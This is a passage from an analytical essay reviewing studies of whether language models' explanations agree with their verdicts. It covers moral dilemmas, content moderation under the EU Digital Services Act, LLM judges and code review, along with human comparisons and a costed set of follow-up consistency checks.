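| It habitually answers "yes" or "no" | 2 | Ask the question again with the wording reversed |
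| It adds reasons to be helpful | 1 | Ask only for the decision |
| Its reply varied by chance | 3 | Repeat both prompts many times |
| It has a different view of what reasons must do | 1 and 4 | Ask what rule it applies, and replace its own reasons with another model's |

The last control compares how a model judges its own reasons with how it judges another model's reasons for the same verdicts. Suppose it rejects 80% of its own reasons as insufficient. If it also rejects 80% of the other model's reasons, it probably applies a strict standard to reasons from any model. If it accepts most of them, its own reasons may be worse, which a researcher could check by asking a third model to judge both sets.

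### Answering a different question

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that the Rhine is longer than the Danube. Do I believe that the Rhine is longer than the Danube?" The answer is yes, even though the Danube is longer. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked ten open models questions of this form about 500 true claims and 500 false ones. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on the false claims than on the true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on the false claims.

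A sample of the models' written reasoning suggests why. In 42.9% of replies, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those replies were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other replies. The models seem to have answered "Is this true?" instead of the question they were asked, "Do I believe this?"

To test this, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to check facts. For four common expressions of belief, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The instruction not to check gave the models no information about the claims, so they must already have been able to answer many of the questions they had got wrong.

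However, "yes" was always the correct answer, so an instruction that only made the models more likely to answer "yes" would also have raised accuracy. Shuffling the order of the options ruled out a bias toward the first option, but not toward the word "yes". Nguyen and Salim suggest including questions such as "Do I not believe X?" in later work, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

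Another of their experiments does control for a lean towards "yes", though it worked clearly in only one model. They altered Llama 3.1 8B so that it paid less attention to the words of the claim while answering. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. They also asked whether the false claim was true, to which the right answer was "no". Accuracy on that question fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not just become more likely to say "yes".

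Task confusion is still a fault when the question is this clear. But the fault is in how the model interprets the question, so it does not show that the model cannot tell a belief from a fact.

### Saying yes to both

Reversing a question's wording is a simple control, but the results can be hard to interpret. Braun asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several wordings, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of these. Braun found a lean towards "no" by comparing each wording with a neutral choice between two options, but it was clear only in English.

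Comparing the two reversed wordings with each other gives a different result. Of 3,394 English questions, Llama-3.3-70B answered yes to 1,289 in the "agree" version and 3,125 in the "disagree" version. The total, 4,414, exceeds the number of questions by 1,020, so the model must have answered yes to both versions of at least 1,020 questions, or 30%. The same calculation gives minimums of 20% for Mistral, 26% for Llama-3.1-8B and 28% for Gemma. GPT-4o's answers were nearly balanced, although cases where it answered yes to both versions could have been offset by cases where it answered no to both.

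This looks like a tendency to answer "yes", the opposite of Braun's conclusion. But the models may instead have misread "disagree" and answered the simpler question of whether the clause was valid. Reversing the wording therefore reveals a problem but not always its cause, so a researcher also needs the comprehension check.

A model that tends to say yes can also look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether it had that property. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes, after controlling for their accuracy on medical exam questions. Going from chance-level to perfect self-agreement corresponded to roughly three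 times the odds of reproducing a mistake.

That result comes from comparing only ten models (*p* = 0.036). Within a single model, self-agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they did not fully separate consistency from a tendency to endorse whatever the prompt contains. A model that approves its own work too readily would score well on many of their tests without understanding the concepts any better.

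### Chance, and how to measure it

Premise 3 is the easiest to check, because a researcher only has to run the prompts again. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of the runs gave the most common result for that test. Conflicts were 5.6 percentage points less repeatable than agreements, so chance accounts for some of the inconsistency in their study but probably not much.

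Chance matters more when the effect of a change is small. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The researchers also varied the prompt format for a smaller sample.

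| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| A different point of view, such as the third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions to give a verdict | 55.0% |

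When the models judged the original dilemma three times, they gave at least one different verdict in 8.3% of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is mostly noise. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 8.3% counts any disagreement among three verdicts, while the 7.5% compares one new verdict with the most common of the original three. If each unstable dilemma wavers between two verdicts, a comparable noise rate would be between a third and two-thirds of 8.3%, or about 3% to 6%. Surface edits therefore probably had a small real effect. For GPT-4.1, the effect is clear even without this correction, since surface edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts and repetition changed 3.9%.

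### Changes that might be good reasons

The effect of point of view is much too large to be noise, so the argument depends on premise 4. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict. But a third-person story may read as a neutral report, while the same story in the first person is one side's account of a quarrel, which a careful reader might reasonably trust less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly change who seems responsible and how clear people's intentions are.

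Persuasive remarks are even less suitable as a test of brittleness, because some of them, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", are evidence about the narrator. But a remark with no new facts could also have a large effect. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Perhaps they took his confidence as a sign that he had not considered her side, but that is a weak reason to change the verdict.

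The changes to the prompt's format are better evidence of brittleness, because moving an instruction to the system prompt adds nothing to the story, but the size of the effect is less certain. The sample for these tests contained equal numbers of the four verdicts, whereas in ordinary cases the verdict was that the other party was at fault 55.6% of the time. That verdict was also the most stable, so the sample contained an unusually large share of dilemmas whose verdicts change easily. This makes it hard to support the paper's claim that format matters more than content. The 55.0% for prompts without instructions also includes some classification error, since a model converted free-form advice into a verdict and two human raters agreed on the right conversion only 66.1% of the time.

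Most of the changes occurred in dilemmas that had no clear answer. Content changes affected only 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party, but a much larger share of verdicts that blamed no one (the paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0%). If a model assigns a 51% probability to blaming the narrator, a trivial edit could reverse its verdict while hardly affecting how it weighs the case. Researchers would need the probabilities of the verdicts as well as the verdicts to distinguish this from a large change in its assessment.

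### The limited gain from longer reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering were only a little more stable than ordinary models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them on the smaller sample: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. These models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, compared with 22% to 28% for ordinary models when one structured format replaced another. Among the four, the rates ranged from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B, which often reconsidered its answer in its written reasoning.

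Verdicts were less stable when the models re-examined their reasoning. They matched across the three prompt formats 37.9% of the time when the models did this under all three, compared with 76.2% when they did it under none of them. The checking itself may not have caused the instability. Harder dilemmas probably prompted both the checking and the changes, because when one model checked its reasoning on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time. Longer reasoning cannot settle a dilemma that has no clear answer, so these cases are a poor test of its benefits.

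### Counting disagreements as contradictions

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports in its abstract that models contradicted themselves at rates of up to 78% when judging similar cases under one ethical framework. The experiment used four scenarios and three frameworks: deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their results; and virtue ethics, which considers the character of the person acting. For each combination of scenario and framework, three prompts described the same scenario with different arguments. Three small models answered every prompt once, giving 108 replies. The researchers and AI agents translated the replies into formal logic, then compared each model's three replies for each combination in pairs.

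The 78% comes from a single combination, in which seven of nine pairs conflicted, about whether to lie to a dying woman with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Across all the combinations, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%. Some of the printed averages are wrong. For virtue ethics, the table gives an overall rate of 13.75%, but its entries average about 8%.

Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts differed in more than style. One described the lie as a violation of the duty to be truthful, and another described telling the truth as rigid obedience to a rule. Both included the question "Is this morally correct?", but "this" referred to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second, so a model could properly give different answers.

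Some of the conflicts were not contradictions either. In one reply, Llama said the morality of the lie depended on motives and consequences. In another, it said the decision depended on weighing honesty against harm, including long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues count these replies as conflicting because the two conditions are not equivalent, but both can be true. Premise 1 therefore fails in this example, as well as premise 4.

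### Stating a concept and using it

A more troubling inconsistency occurs when a model explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, called this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. For example, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, completed such a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

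One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, which the study reports as a 55% failure rate because it doubles the figure so that guessing scores 100%.

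A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling and to the lack of a human comparison. The paper assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. This objection is strong, because the paper claims that the models fail in ways that no human would. However, the post overcorrects by halving the figures for all three tasks, when the paper doubled only the one for classification.

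Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test much closer to a follow-up probe. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. Without the doubling, the rates of self-contradiction were 32% for GPT-4o, 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. The two models trained for reasoning contradicted themselves far less often, but DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at applying concepts correctly. Its errors were therefore more like a consistent misunderstanding than a set of conflicting answers.

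The improvement did not extend to another test, in which the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. In that test, o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time. GPT-4o had the worst score for self-contradiction in this study, but came close to the maximum score on several similar tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig. A score from one such test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model grasps concepts in general.

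A failure to apply knowledge can sometimes be reduced with a hint. Suppose a shopper takes a carton of milk to the till without knowing it has gone sour. A model might correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour, then predict that she will complain about it instead of paying for it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of questions about people's mental states correctly but only 28.9% of questions about what those people would do. Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its accuracy on the questions about behavior to 63.2%. Brief additional training on related questions raised it further, to 69.7%.

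The questions had two options, so 28.9% is well below chance. The model must have been making a systematic error, perhaps by predicting what someone with all the facts would do. The reminder removed much of that error but left accuracy only 13 points above chance. Saxena and colleagues point out that such a recovery shows the original score understated what the model could achieve, but doesn't prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge. Help with one task could also harm another. Giving Llama answered examples raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy in judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

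### Simple orderings

People can dispute premise 4 in moral dilemmas, but not when the question is which event came first. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare every pair in a set of about 20 items, for example by saying which of two people was born first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline can fit its answers. The inconsistency score estimates how many answers would have to change to produce a single order, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

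When the models relied on memory, DeepSeek-R1 had inconsistency scores between 1% and 10% on three sets of dates, and Llama-3-8B between 24% and 27%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Qwen3-235B, one of the largest, scored between 21% and 63%. These high scores don't necessarily mean that the model has a confused idea of time. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "before" would score 100%. The score alone doesn't distinguish such a fixed habit from random answers.

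The best models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. In this version, Lin and colleagues measured plain errors, and o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made none when given the coordinates of 20 invented places. When the prompt instead gave only the distance and direction from each place to the next, the models had to combine many steps. GPT-4o then got more than 72% of the comparisons wrong, DeepSeek-R1 about 26%, and o4-mini at most 3%. On a family tree of 11 people, the error rate was 2% for o4-mini, 14% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

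These results suggest that training for reasoning helps most on questions with a definite answer that the model can work out step by step. None of the studies in this section includes the leading models of late 2026, which would probably make few mistakes on such small puzzles. It is less clear how much they would improve on the moral dilemmas.

### How people compare

People also fail tests of this kind. In 2000, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most students condemned the pair. An interviewer pointed out that the story excluded the students' reasons, such as the risk of pregnancy. Many kept their verdict but admitted they could not explain it, which the psychologists called moral dumbfounding.

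Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed this interpretation in 2015. They found that people tended not to believe the act was harmless, so they still had a reason to condemn it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the verdict is based on it. Few of their participants stated a reason based on harm, endorsed it and applied it consistently to other cases. The dispute closely resembles the one about toxicity probes, where a model that rejects a reason may be reasoning badly or may not share the researcher's assumptions.

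Choice blindness is an even closer parallel. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In a later experiment, the researchers secretly reversed some statements on a survey of moral opinions that participants had just completed. Of 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

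Researchers disagree about how much this reveals about people's access to their own reasons. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, but an interviewer helped some participants recall how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. They had access to their reasons but needed help to retrieve them, much as Llama needed a reminder to use what it had identified about a character's beliefs.

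These experiments were designed to provoke failures, so they don't provide a normal human baseline for the models. They do count against the stronger conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that a model that contradicts itself is not reasoning at all, because the same standard would imply that most of the people in the survey experiment were not reasoning either.

### Beliefs that cannot all be true

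Some inconsistency may be reasonable. In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in their new book but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. The author's beliefs cannot all be true, yet each one seems justified. If a book makes 200 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 13%.

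Whether this *preface paradox* excuses a conflict depends on how many claims are involved. If *n* claims cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. A coherent person's average confidence in the claims can therefore be at most 1 − 1/*n*. This limit is 99.5% for 200 claims, so someone can be nearly certain of each, but it is only 67% for three claims and 50% for two.

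The belief graphs that Kassner and colleagues built contain more than 350 statements each, so a model could reasonably accept almost every statement in one while expecting a few to be wrong. A single broken rule in such a graph is harder to excuse. If a model accepts two premises, accepts that they entail a conclusion, and rejects the conclusion, the four claims conflict, and its average confidence in them should be at most 75%. If it orders three events in a circle (A before B, B before C, and C before A), its average confidence in the three comparisons should be at most 67%.

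The excuse hardly applies to pairs of directly opposed answers. A model cannot confidently answer "yes" both when asked if it agrees that a clause is valid and when asked if it disagrees. Nor can it be confident both that one reason is enough for a verdict and that a longer list containing that reason is not, unless the added reasons weaken the case. However, many probes accept only "yes" or "no", so the answers don't show when a model barely favors one over the other. Asking for a probability would show whether the answers really conflict.

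Gilbert Harman gave a different defence of inconsistency in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that logic determines which statements follow from which, but does not by itself determine what a person should believe next. Someone who discovers a conflict between two beliefs may not know which to give up, and may sensibly keep both for now while avoiding conclusions that depend on the conflict. Harman also thought it pointless to fill one's mind with every trivial consequence of one's beliefs.

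Harman's argument excuses a model that has never worked out some distant consequence of its reasons. The excuse is weaker when researchers ask about the consequence directly, because the model then has to consider it. Harman also allows patience with a conflict to someone who has noticed it, but a model that answers each probe in a fresh conversation has no access to its other answer. Researchers could show it both answers and ask which one, if either, it would withdraw. If it gave up the weaker answer for a good reason, it would show that it can repair the conflict. If it defended both with equal confidence, Harman's argument would no longer excuse it.

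## What inconsistency means for those who use the explanations

People who act on a model's explanation usually need only some of the relations between its reasons and its verdict to hold. Someone appealing a comment's removal needs to know whether any one of the reasons would have been enough alone. A student needs the written critique of an essay to match its score. A programmer needs a list of faults complete enough that fixing them all will get the code accepted. Joint sufficiency doesn't guarantee this, because faults missing from the list could also be enough for rejection.

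### Appealing against a moderation decision

Suppose a website removes the night-shift comment for the model's three reasons and sends the author the list. He could receive the same list whether each reason is sufficient alone or all three are necessary, but his chance of winning an appeal would differ. Say he has a 50% chance of refuting each reason, independently of the others. If each reason is sufficient alone, he has to refute all three, and his appeal succeeds 12.5% of the time. If all three are necessary, refuting any one is enough, and his appeal succeeds 87.5% of the time.

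Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content as illegal or as a breach of their terms. The duty covers removing or demoting a post, stopping payments and suspending an account. It does not apply to deceptive bulk advertising, or to users whose contact details the service lacks. According to *Article 17*, an unofficial online guide, the statement must also identify the facts behind the decision and disclose any automated decision-making.

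A statement can be clear and specific about three faults in a comment without indicating whether one alone would have been enough for removal. The platform's rules may settle this, since Article 14 requires platforms to set out their restrictions in plain and unambiguous language. If the terms state that any insult leads to removal, the author knows that his appeal will fail unless he refutes the first reason. If the terms prohibit only "abusive conduct", he can't tell how many reasons he has to refute. Article 15 also requires regular reports on the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, but a platform could produce these reports without testing whether its stated reasons fit its decisions.

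The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.8 billion such statements from 367 platforms in six months, or about 21 million a day, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The most frequently reported violation was the catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which gives an appellant very little to refute. Automated moderation includes much simpler software than language models, so the figures don't show how many of these reasons came from a model. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) puts internal appeals at 165 million over two years, 30% of which led to a reversal. People presumably appeal against the more doubtful decisions, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower.

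The rule that a user has to argue against may depend on which model the platform uses. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, divided into 177 rules. For posts that Bluesky had already flagged, the models also had to justify their decisions and quote the relevant parts of the policy. The rank correlation between how often two open models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, cited each rule was 0.82 when they chose the same label and 0.58 when they chose different ones. The divergence between their citations, which would be 0 if they were identical, rose from 0.08 to 0.36. For example, when gemma4 labelled a post "rude" and qwen3.5 considered it safe, gemma4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions.

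This is partly reassuring, because reasons that support their verdicts should differ when the verdicts do. But a model that has chosen "rude" will naturally quote the rule on rudeness, whether or not it used that rule to decide. The models also disagreed less often than they agreed, so the frequencies for disagreements come from a smaller sample and vary more by chance. The study compares models with each other, so each could be consistent with itself even if one would keep a user's post up and the other would remove it.

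Clearer definitions in the policy may help less than a user would hope. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed to express pride or solidarity. Members of those communities had classified each use. No model reliably agreed with them, and all the models did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

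That comparison is loose, because the analysis of justifications looked at distinctive words, which a model can easily copy from a definition in its prompt. The definition is less likely to change a yes-or-no decision. The finding still gives appellants reason for caution, because a platform's reply may correctly explain what a reclaimed slur is even if that explanation had no influence on the decision.

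### Critiques that do not match the score

In automated grading, a critique must at least support the mark. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this for judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, here to medical and scientific questions. The judge read an answer and one criterion from a marking scheme, wrote a critique and decided whether the answer met the criterion. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then checked whether the critique supported the decision. Two judges graded answers from two small models in two subjects, which made eight settings.

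The auditor's instructions contained a norm much like the one for toxicity. A critique supported "met" only if it covered every required part of the criterion, but it supported "not met" if it identified a single missing part. The norm is better justified here than for toxicity because the judge's instructions stated that an answer fails if it misses any part, so the researchers didn't have to guess which rule the judge should have applied.

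In seven of the eight settings, critiques matched decisions more often when the judge gave its decision first. That order helps a student who wants coherent feedback, but a critique written after the decision cannot have influenced it. The judge may have been better at justifying a decision it had already given than at drawing the right conclusion from its own comments.

True-or-false decisions also matched their critiques more often than scores from 0 to 10 did, again in seven of the eight settings. The auditor was told to allow small differences in how a judge might score partial success, so its being too strict about numbers is unlikely to explain the gap. When the judge assessed all the criteria in one prompt to save queries, the match became substantially worse for the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B. For the larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, it improved in some cases and worsened in others.

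A poor match between a critique and its mark matters only to people who read the critique, such as a student who relies on it to decide what to revise. Zhang and colleagues used the judges' marks to train other models, and the 0-to-10 scores gave better results than true-or-false decisions in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the critiques matched the scores less well. The training used only the numbers.

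A model's scores for answers can conflict with its own choices between them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. They had 13 models score each answer separately and choose the better answer in every pair. The two methods agreed if the answer with the higher score also won the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, which did best, they agreed in 77.7% of cases when the six answers came from models of very different ability, but in only 41.5% when all six came from the same model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they agreed in 32.5% of cases when all six came from the same model.

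Some of these conflicts may be mild. Answers from one model are often about equally good, so a judge might give two of them the same score and then pick one as slightly better when comparing them. If tied scores count as conflicts, the low figures exaggerate how often the judge's preference was reversed. Still, a teacher who ranks similar essays by a model's scores should expect the model's direct comparisons to contradict much of that ranking.

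Human graders are not clearly more consistent than models. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 of the questions, with each pair presented in both orders. The two judgements did not match for 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates on the full set of questions were 7.2% and 25.0%. However, a different student judged each order, so the human rates, unlike the model's, include disagreement between people. Mismatches of this kind fell by 16.1% when a model judge wrote a marking scheme once for each question and used it for every comparison.

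### Rationales in code review

One bug is enough to reject a program, so a list of bugs can justify rejection and still leave others out. But the rationale has to agree with the verdict before those omissions become a concern.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each program met its requirements. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both, plus a corrected program if the verdict was "no". GPT-4o then compared each explanation with its verdict, without judging the code.

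GPT-4o found 61 contradictions in its own replies, 98 in those of Llama-3.1-8B, 147 in those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 158 in those of Mistral Small 3.1. Jin and Chen report counts instead of rates, but each model explained more than 1,400 verdicts under each of two prompts. If GPT-4o checked all the explanations, the models' contradiction rates were about 2% to 6%. Also counting rationales too vague to support either verdict raises Gemini's figure to about 11%. GPT-4o's low count is somewhat suspect because it was grading its own replies.

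The direction of the contradictions matters more to a programmer than their number. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model rejected the code but described it as correct, so a programmer who trusted the verdict would waste time on a working program. In 88% of its contradictions, Gemini did the opposite, approving code while describing defects in it. Llama and Mistral did the same in more than 70% of theirs. An automated system that reads only the verdict would let these bugs through, even though the explanation describes them.

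Most of the wrong verdicts came with rationales that matched them. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 74.1% when it also had to explain, and 87.9% (451 programs) when it had to explain and propose a fix. With that last prompt, the evaluator found only 17 contradictory or unclear rationales among all of GPT-4o's MBPP replies, so at least 434 of the 451 wrong rejections (96%) had a rationale that supported the rejection. Across all the models, nearly half the rationales for wrong rejections claimed a logic error, often without an example that would expose it, and another 14% relied on a requirement the models had invented.

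Correct rejections could also mislead. The models described the symptom correctly in 91% to 100% of these cases, but that is easy when most bugs produce the wrong output. They identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The reason (the symptom) was usually right, but the sub-reason (the type of bug), which a programmer needs to make the repair, was often wrong.

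Unlike comments and essays, programs can be run. Jin and Chen ran each rejected program alongside the model's proposed fix. The system reversed the rejection if both passed the tests and behaved identically, since the supposed fault then made no difference, or if the fix broke a working program. Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though the models accepted slightly more programs with bugs in most settings. Much of this gain came from the experiment's design, because the correct programs were certain to pass the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with tests that good could run them without asking a model.

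### Whether readers notice the faults

Inconsistency does the most damage when it goes unnoticed, because a reader who spots a bad explanation can discount it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people recruited online. Each person saw one picture with a short story about a moral situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some saw sound reasoning. For the others, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Everyone then said, in this order, whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

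| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

These rates overstate how often readers noticed the errors, since 15.5% reported an error in sound reasoning. If the same share would have reported one whatever they read, only about 28% noticed the missing step and 63% the contradiction. The question also prompted people to look for errors, which few do when they skim an explanation in everyday use.

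When an explanation leaves out a step, the remaining reasons don't quite justify the verdict, which is close to a failure of joint sufficiency. Readers are worst at noticing this fault, which a probe of the full list is meant to detect. But not every omission is a fault. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, just as few people would add "and insults are toxic" to a complaint about an insult.

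Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who agreed more were also somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). Agreement may make people careless, or people who find an error may agree less because they have good reason to doubt the verdict. Park and colleagues do not claim a cause. They found that readers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as readers of sound reasoning did (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed it trusted the system far less (1.99).

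Confident wording made people less likely to report errors in an explanation (40.5% of the time, compared with 50.4% for hedged wording), but it hardly changed their agreement or trust. These rates are too low to cover only flawed explanations, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms about sound reasoning. However, the drop was largest for missing steps, which were already the hardest fault to notice.

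Asking another model to check the reasoning finds contradictions more reliably than missing steps. Six models detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. Park and colleagues also ran the check five times on each explanation. On average, a single run detected 28.4% of the missing steps. If the runs had been independent, five of them would have caught about 81% of the missing steps at least once, but they caught only 42%. Most of the misses were therefore systematic, so repeating the check was a poor way to find the missing steps.

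Changing the prompt worked better. A general prompt detected 31% of the missing steps, and one that described the possible types of error detected 79%. Both had a false-alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps detected 90%, but its false-alarm rate was 50%. Suppose 20 explanations in 100 lack a step. The second prompt would flag about 16 of those and 16 sound ones, while the third would flag 18 and 40. The third prompt would therefore catch two more faulty explanations but raise 24 more false alarms, which might be acceptable for a medical report but hardly for routine moderation.

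### Checks and what they cost

Anyone with access to the model can run follow-up probes before relying on its explanation. The table gives the number of extra queries these probes require for a list of *n* reasons, where *n* is at least three.

| Check | What it tests | Queries | If *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the full list and ask whether it is enough | Joint sufficiency | 1 | 1 |
| Show each reason alone | Individual sufficiency | *n* | 3 |
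| Leave out each reason in turn | Necessity | *n* | 3 |
| Repeat these probes with the question reversed | A habit of answering "yes" or "no" | 2*n* + 1 | 7 |
| Ask whether the list justifies the opposite verdict, in both wordings | Support for this verdict in particular | 2 | 2 |
| Show a list from another case, in both wordings | A habit of accepting any list | 2 | 2 |
| Ask what rule the model applies | Whether one reason ought to be enough | 1 | 1 |
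| Total | | 4*n* + 7 | 19 |

With three reasons, these checks cover every possible selection, but with more reasons they miss some. Ten reasons have 1,023 possible selections, but these checks examine only 21, so they would miss a contradiction between two selections of five. Testing every selection soon becomes impractical, because each additional reason roughly doubles the number of selections.

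The queries can be cheap. Feng and colleagues estimate that 19,500 judgements with an inexpensive model cost less than $7, even with prompts of up to about 1,900 tokens on average. At that rate, 19 queries cost less than a cent. Running them on all 165 million appeals, with three reasons in each, would cost about $1.1 million over two years. Using a leading model or asking for long written replies would cost much more.

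If each reply has a 5% chance of being wrong, a sound explanation will fail at least one of the 19 queries 62% of the time. It therefore makes more sense to repeat a failed query a few times than to throw out the explanation. This also takes fewer queries than running all 19 five times, which would take 95.

Most people need only a few of these checks. When someone appealing a removal refutes one of the model's reasons, a moderator can delete that reason and ask the model, in both wordings, whether the others still justify the removal. If the model's answers depend on the wording, a person should decide the appeal. A teacher can give the model the critique and the marking scheme in a new conversation, without the original score, and ask what score they support. A programmer's best check is to run the code.

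The person with the most at stake usually can't run tests of a model's consistency. Someone whose post a platform has removed receives the platform's reasons but has no access to the model that wrote them. He could ask another model whether the reasons justify the removal, and its answer might strengthen his appeal, but it wouldn't show whether the platform's model is consistent with its own reasons. Only the platform, or a regulator with access to its system, can test that.

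Passing all 19 queries would not show that the verdict is right, or that the model cited every factor that influenced it. To find an uncited factor, a moderator would have to change a detail of the case, such as the writer's apparent nationality, and see whether the verdict changes.

A good result for one comment does not guarantee a good result for the next. If a platform tests 100 randomly chosen explanations and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of its explanations would fail. But the platforms in the European database together make roughly 9 million fully automated decisions a day, and a 3% failure rate across all of those would mean about 270,000 faulty explanations a day.
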